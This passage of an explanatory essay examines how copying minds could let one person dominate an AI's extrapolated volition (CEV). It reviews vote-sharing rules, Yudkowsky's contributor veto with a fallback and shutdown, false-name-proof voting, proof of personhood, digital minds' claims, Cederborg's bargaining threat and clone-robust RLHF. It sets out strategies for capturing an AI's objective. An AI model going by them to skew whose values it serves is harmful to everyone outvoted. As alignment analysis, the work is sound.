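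Giving each original person one vote, shared with any copies, is the best of the counting rules against Dr. Evil. He and his trillion copies would have one vote in about 8 billion, however different he made them, while twins would keep two. A scientist who copied himself for research would not accidentally outvote everyone else. Thomas Cederborg later argued that even a tiny share can be dangerous under some ways of bargaining, but Dr. Evil would still have gained nothing by copying himself. The AI would have to trace every upload to its original, which seems feasible for a machine that can model minds well enough to extrapolate them.

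Making copies share one vote is unfair to those who become people in their own right. Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that divides into a thousand individuals, merges again with everyone's memories, and then divides once more, all within four days. After the second division, 200 of the copies leave to lead separate lives. If every copy has a full vote, the monster can divide whenever it wants to win an election. If all the copies share one vote, those who leave are poor and underrepresented unless they merge again, which might be much like dying.

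Under Dearnaley's rule, each of the 200 would have a thousandth of a vote. That may be fair at first, but it is much harder to defend after fifty years, when they have different friends and opposite politics, and harder still if the same fraction applies to their moral worth. Kent's argument for discounting near-identical lives would no longer apply to people who had lived apart for so long. Someone in the 2013 thread similarly worried that if a person made a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of the property and of any guaranteed minimum income, the copies might not have enough to live on.

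A programmer could let the copies' votes grow as they diverge. But then Dr. Evil could make copies that diverge in everything except their loyalty to him, and the AI would again need a measure of similarity. Minds with no single original pose another problem. If two people merge, the result might inherit both votes, so an attacker could gain weight by persuading others to merge with him. If someone designs a mind from scratch, there is no biological individual to count. Denying such a mind a vote might exclude a person, but if each one got a full vote, an attacker could design a trillion of them.

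### Letting a smaller group check the result

JGWeissman suggested in the 2010 thread that the programmers could first extrapolate a small, hand-picked group of moral philosophers. That group's CEV would set the weights for extrapolating everyone else, so the programmers would not need to find the right rule themselves. It would probably count a trillion Dr. Evils as one person. Kodos96 asked who would pick the philosophers, and proposed a third tier to do it. JGWeissman answered that the Singularity Institute would pick them, because people have to trust someone and a small group would be building the AI anyway.

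Kodos96 thought that consulting only philosophers defeated the purpose of CEV, and that they might as well write their own Ten Commandments. JGWeissman replied that the AI would ask them only what was a fair way to combine people's wishes, not what outcome they wanted. Torekp said that the AI could then ask everyone what was fair, because Dr. Evil's copies would honestly answer that they didn't care. Nesov countered that a copy might just as honestly answer that it was fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe. Asking only the philosophers avoids that problem, but one of them could be a psychopath. The post in favour of a selective CEV acknowledges that a psychopath's humane values may not win out under extrapolation, and that this matters less in a larger group.

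Yudkowsky's later procedure on Arbital also uses two groups, but only one of them shapes the outcome. He designed it for a harsher version of his 2004 worry about selfish majorities, in which 90% of people are "selfish bastards" who would vote to own artificial people as slaves. It has three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and they vote yes or no on the result. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
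2. If they refuse, the AI computes a Fallback CEV. It starts again from all existing humans but discards every extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate other people's volitions or care about their welfare. The contributors vote again.
3. If they refuse a second time, the AI shuts down safely and the programmers think again.

Yudkowsky also removes strategic thinking at each vote. The people in the base are extrapolated as if nobody would check them. The contributors must judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow, and must not reject it merely because they expect to like the fallback better. He saw poetic justice in the fallback, because someone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally can hardly complain if the AI unilaterally leaves them out.

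Dr. Evil has contributed nothing, so his copies would have no say in either vote. But a moderate villain might get past the first vote by taking 99% of the universe and letting everyone else live comfortably in the rest. The contributors might well decide that this was not too horrible, and then the AI would never compute the fallback.

If they did refuse, the fallback would probably expel the Dr. Evil of the story, because he wants to rule and doesn't care what others want. Whatever removes him also removes all trillion copies, without anyone having to count them. The programmers would still have to define "others" carefully. A copy willing to share power with its fellow copies cares about 99% of the minds in the base, so it might pass a badly written test for generosity.

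The fallback also filters people by their motives, so it would not remove the scientist with his trillion branches, or a kind fanatic who had copied himself a trillion times because he believed everyone would be happier under his religion. Either man would keep more than 99% of the weight, and only the second vote could stop him. If that vote went against him, the AI would shut down, which would suit Dr. Evil as well as any other deadlock.

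The choice of checkers partly answers Christiano, since it gives researchers and investors a veto. Yudkowsky suggests measuring contributions by some mix of what people did, what they could reasonably expect to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. An attacker can't increase a donation by splitting it among copies, though a rich one could give more. But the comparison with what people could have done would reward copying, because a copy that owns one dollar and donates it has done everything it could.

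## Multiplied voters in work on voting, digital minds and AI training, up to 2026

Something similar to Dr. Evil's scheme is possible in ordinary online polls. In the worldwide vote to choose the New Seven Wonders of the World, people could vote by phone or online, and online voters only had to give an email address. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that the organisers also sold additional votes, but a second email address was much cheaper. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when someone gains influence in a system by entering it under many false identities.

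Websites have only partial defences against people opening multiple accounts. A puzzle that only humans can solve stops a program from opening accounts, but a patient person can still open several by hand. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be generous, because many people may share one address. Such measures can stop a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, but a few extra votes may be enough to swing an election. Conitzer and Yokoo therefore ask whether a voting rule could make extra votes useless.

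### Voting rules that make extra votes useless

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting additional votes under other names. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, because if one person wants A and two want B, the first can open two more accounts and win by three votes to two.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, worked out how much such a rule can achieve, in a 2007 seminar version and a 2008 publication. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) considers rules that may use chance. Each voter ranks a fixed set of options, and the rule gives every option a probability of winning. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. No voter may ever do better by not voting, or gain from casting additional votes, even ones that differ from their first.

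Conitzer proves that a rule meets these conditions if and only if it works as follows. With some fixed probability k, from 0 to 1, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

Suppose the only options are A and B, and k is 0, the value at which votes matter most. If 100 people want A and one wants B, each option has a 50% chance. The odds are the same for 8 billion people against one, or for a trillion against 8 billion. Dr. Evil would gain nothing by copying himself, but only because he would already have a 50% chance without any copies.

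With more options, the votes matter even less. If every voter ranks the same one of ten options first, it wins only 20% of the time, because the random pair usually leaves it out. An outcome that Dr. Evil ranks first and everyone else ranks last would win 10% of the time.

Copies all want the same thing and would cast the same vote, so Conitzer's condition may be stricter than necessary for them. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) relaxes it to forbid only gains from repeating one's own vote. The paper considers rules that don't use chance and voters whose rankings contain no ties. Suppose a copy of an existing voter joins the election. If repeating a vote never helps the voter, the original must like the old result at least as much as the new one. If voting never hurts the voter, the copy must like the new result at least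 as much as the old one. The two share a ranking with no ties, so the results must be identical.

Each ranking therefore counts once, however many people hold it, much as in the election with one vote per party that Tiiba ridiculed in 2010. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that no deterministic rule can meet both conditions and treat all options alike. For example, if one voter prefers A and another prefers B, treating the options alike leaves the rule no way to pick a winner.

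There is an exception when a group chooses which items to include in a set and nobody's opinion of one item depends on the others. The group can include every item that at least one voter wants, or only those that all voters want, and in both cases a voter gains nothing by voting twice. Requiring unanimity would protect against Dr. Evil's copies, but it would also let any one person stop the AI from curing a disease. The exception disappears once opinions of one item can depend on the others, as when a hiring committee would be glad to have either of two professors but not both.

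Another defence is to make extra votes costly. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) assume that winning is worth 1 to each voter, that the first vote is free, and that every further vote costs c. If both options receive votes and option A leads by d votes, their rule gives A a probability of ½ + cd, up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises a voter's chance of winning by at most c, so its expected benefit never exceeds its cost. With c at 0.15, a lead of one vote gives A a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of four makes it certain. As the electorate grows, very close results become rare, so the majority almost always wins.

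This rule is much better for an ordinary online poll, but it would do little against Dr. Evil. The cost c is relative to the value of winning, and for someone who wants the whole future, adding one more copy to a compressed archive costs practically nothing by comparison. If c were one trillionth, a lead of 8 billion votes would raise A's chance of winning only from 50% to 50.8%.

People who agree can also share the cost of extra votes, and copies of one man would be especially well suited to this. Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule that resists such groups, but it follows the majority far less reliably. If c is 0.1 and between one third and two thirds of voters prefer A, a very large electorate gets the opposite of what the majority wants at least 40% of the time.

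### False identities and real copies

No voting rule can ignore extra votes without largely ignoring numbers, so the remaining option is to make sure that each person votes only once. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wants to do this without asking anyone who they are. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), he calls the general idea proof of personhood and favours a method called the "pseudonym party".

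People gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, when the organisers close the entrances. Everyone then leaves one at a time and has a single code scanned on the way out. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who watched or filmed the event can compare its length with the size of the crowd. Each code serves as an anonymous token for online voting until the next party. Different cities would hold their parties at the same time so nobody could attend two.

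The method relies on each person having only one body, which Ford notes is true "at present". Uploads without bodies would get no tokens, whether they were in Dr. Evil's archive or had uploaded for ordinary reasons. If uploads had robot bodies and the organisers admitted them, each copy could collect a token without lying. Proof of personhood might not prevent this, because it catches one person pretending to be many, and the copies may really be many people.

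This also affects which results count as wrong. Conitzer and Yokoo observe that majority rule maximises voters' total satisfaction if each voter gets 1 when their side wins and 0 when it loses. False accounts undermine this because they add votes without adding anyone who is pleased or disappointed by the result. But if every copy is a person with wishes, a trillion votes represent a trillion voters, and by the same measure Dr. Evil should win, as Scott Alexander accepted in 2010.

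### Digital minds and their claims

Carl Shulman, who had argued in the 2010 thread that a desire to rule might survive extrapolation, later took up the general problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) covers all minds that run on computers, whether uploaded from people or built as AIs. Such minds could multiply without any malicious actor, because software is quick to copy and its owners can keep adding hardware as long as the minds earn enough to pay for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of a lifetime, and the minds' collective claims would grow with their numbers.

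If every digital mind had the same right to a basic income as a human, the payments would have to fall below what a human needs to live on. A government that spent the money where it did the most good would give most of it to digital minds, since the energy that sustains one human for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. Once digital minds were a large majority, equal votes would also give them political control, including over transfer payments and property rights.

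Shulman and Bostrom think that limits on reproduction could be fair. They imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably respond by issuing permits, or by making parents set aside enough money in advance to support their children. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might also require them to share their voting power with their copies, as the 2013 LessWrong thread had proposed.

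Limits that would be acceptable for humans with these abilities may also be acceptable for digital minds that have them. This is a good answer to the charge that such limits are prejudice against software, because they depend on what a mind can do, not what it is made of. But someone would have to enforce them on everyone with enough computers to run such minds, and a villain preparing for CEV would have a strong reason to evade them.

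The two also propose a compromise that would give 99.99% of resources to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and the economy might be so much larger that ordinary people would find the result over 90% as good as having everything. By that reckoning, the 0.8% of the weight that Dr. Evil leaves to everyone else might be plenty, if he were willing to leave them in peace.

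To make the arrangement last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to protect it, which is the copying attack used for a good cause. They recognise that designing minds to consent may be wrong, and compare it to engineering children's attitudes. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that there is no natural default. That is a fair defence of choosing one mind's preferences, but it doesn't justify making enough such minds to outvote everyone else.

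Shulman and Bostrom also cite the principle that neither a mind's material nor its origin affects its moral status, which is hard to reconcile with extrapolating only living humans. A 2023 sentientist version of CEV would cover every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including animals and digital minds. If they were left out, their treatment would depend on how much humans turned out to care about them, which was the danger for the artificial people in Yudkowsky's scenario of a selfish 90%.

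Such a base would be easy to inflate. If the AI tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds that are very easy to please and neglect everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. In the sentientist version, the AI acts at each moment only on the wishes of the beings that exist then. Those beings decide whether to create new minds, knowing that the new minds' wishes will also count once they exist.

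This stops the AI from inflating the count on its own initiative, but people could still inflate it before the AI starts. Dr. Evil's copies would already exist, and he would no longer have to show that they were human. He could use simpler programs, as long as there was some chance that they were sentient. Once his bloc had a majority, it could have the AI create more minds like its own.

### Bargaining that starts from a lottery

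A trillion copies would let Dr. Evil outvote everyone else, but a much smaller number might be enough if people's extrapolated volitions bargain instead of voting. Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's argument to this effect in a note he added to his Arbital article in 2023.

The argument concerns Bostrom's "parliamentary model", originally a way to decide between conflicting moral theories. Each party has limited influence and can use much of it on the questions it cares about most. Yudkowsky liked this for CEV because a few committed vegans could then protect animals from a mostly indifferent majority. But the outcome of any negotiation depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, the fallback is a lottery in which each party has some chance of becoming dictator.

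Suppose 1% of people prefer to create a Hell for everyone except themselves. For the other 99%, Heaven is worth +1, nothing is worth 0, and Hell is worth −100. At best, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them. They would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise of no harm, which is worth 0. The 1% can therefore take the entire future, and they don't have to bluff, because they would build Hell if they won.

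Yudkowsky's note does not discuss copying, but copying would be an easy way to reach 1%. With 8 billion other people, an attacker would need about 81 million copies, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in Dai's story. The attacker needs fewer copies if Hell is worse, roughly 8 billion divided by h if Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good. If h is 27 million, the 300 uploads that Dr. Evil could store without compression would be enough.

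The attacker would have to be unusual, though, because the copies must want others to suffer for its own sake, and that wish must survive extrapolation. Someone who merely wants to rule has no wish for Hell that he could give up in a trade.

Yudkowsky concluded that the bargaining should not start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV. The lottery is also vulnerable to copying. Conitzer and Yokoo use a random dictator as an example of a rule that is not false-name-proof, because each extra identity gives its owner another chance of being chosen. If the bargaining started instead from an AI that does nothing, the 1% would lose its threat but could still block any agreement that had to be unanimous.

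### Estimates of how many digital minds there will be

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people with relevant expertise on when digital minds might appear. It defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and counts only those that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such minds would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050.

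Respondents then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the "welfare capacity" (capacity to be benefited or harmed) of various numbers of humans. The means exclude people who answered "never".

| Equivalent number of humans | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
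| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

On the median estimates, the trillion in Dai's story would arrive by 2050 at the latest, and the 81 million needed for Cederborg's argument would arrive between two and five years after the first digital mind. The means are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries or longer. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The estimates are of welfare capacity, not votes, and respondents expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited.

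*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, January 2026) avoids the question of consciousness by counting AI systems that show enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence. Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes one estimate from the likely demand for different products and another from the supply of AI chips. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95% range covers several orders of magnitude.

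Shiller expects most digital minds to be consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. He counts them as they appear to users, so if one model on one group of chips talks to users as a hundred different virtual friends, he counts a hundred rather than the one he would get by counting models. If such systems ever had votes, the choice between these rules could decide elections. A company that sold a billion companions with similar values could also create the largest voting bloc without trying to influence anything.

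### Pooled human feedback

AI developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. The developers fit a scoring model to these choices, then train the language model to give answers that score well. The scoring model is fitted to everyone's choices together, so a person who supplies more comparisons has more influence. Conitzer and Yokoo describe the same weakness in online ratings, where one person can push an average or a median to almost any value by rating often enough.

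*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) deals with another kind of duplication, near-copies of the answers that raters compare. The usual method gives answers the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, with a penalty for extreme scores. They show that adding near-copies of an answer to the data can significantly change the result. One reason is that raters disagree, so an answer's score depends on which answers it is compared with. If half of those are versions of the same joke, its score will largely reflect how many raters like that joke.

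Their solution is to weight each answer by how similar it is to the others, so that an answer with many near-copies counts for less. They prove that adding more near-copies then has little effect on the scores.

The method protects against duplicated answers but not duplicated people, so someone with a thousand accounts could still submit a thousand people's worth of comparisons. Developers could also try weighting raters by similarity, but that would reduce the influence of people who simply agree with one another, as similarity discounts would in CEV.

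Human raters have one body each, so developers can check identities or limit how many comparisons each person contributes. These safeguards don't help if an AI model does the judging, because a million judgments from copies of one model involve no false identities but all reflect the values of a single judge.
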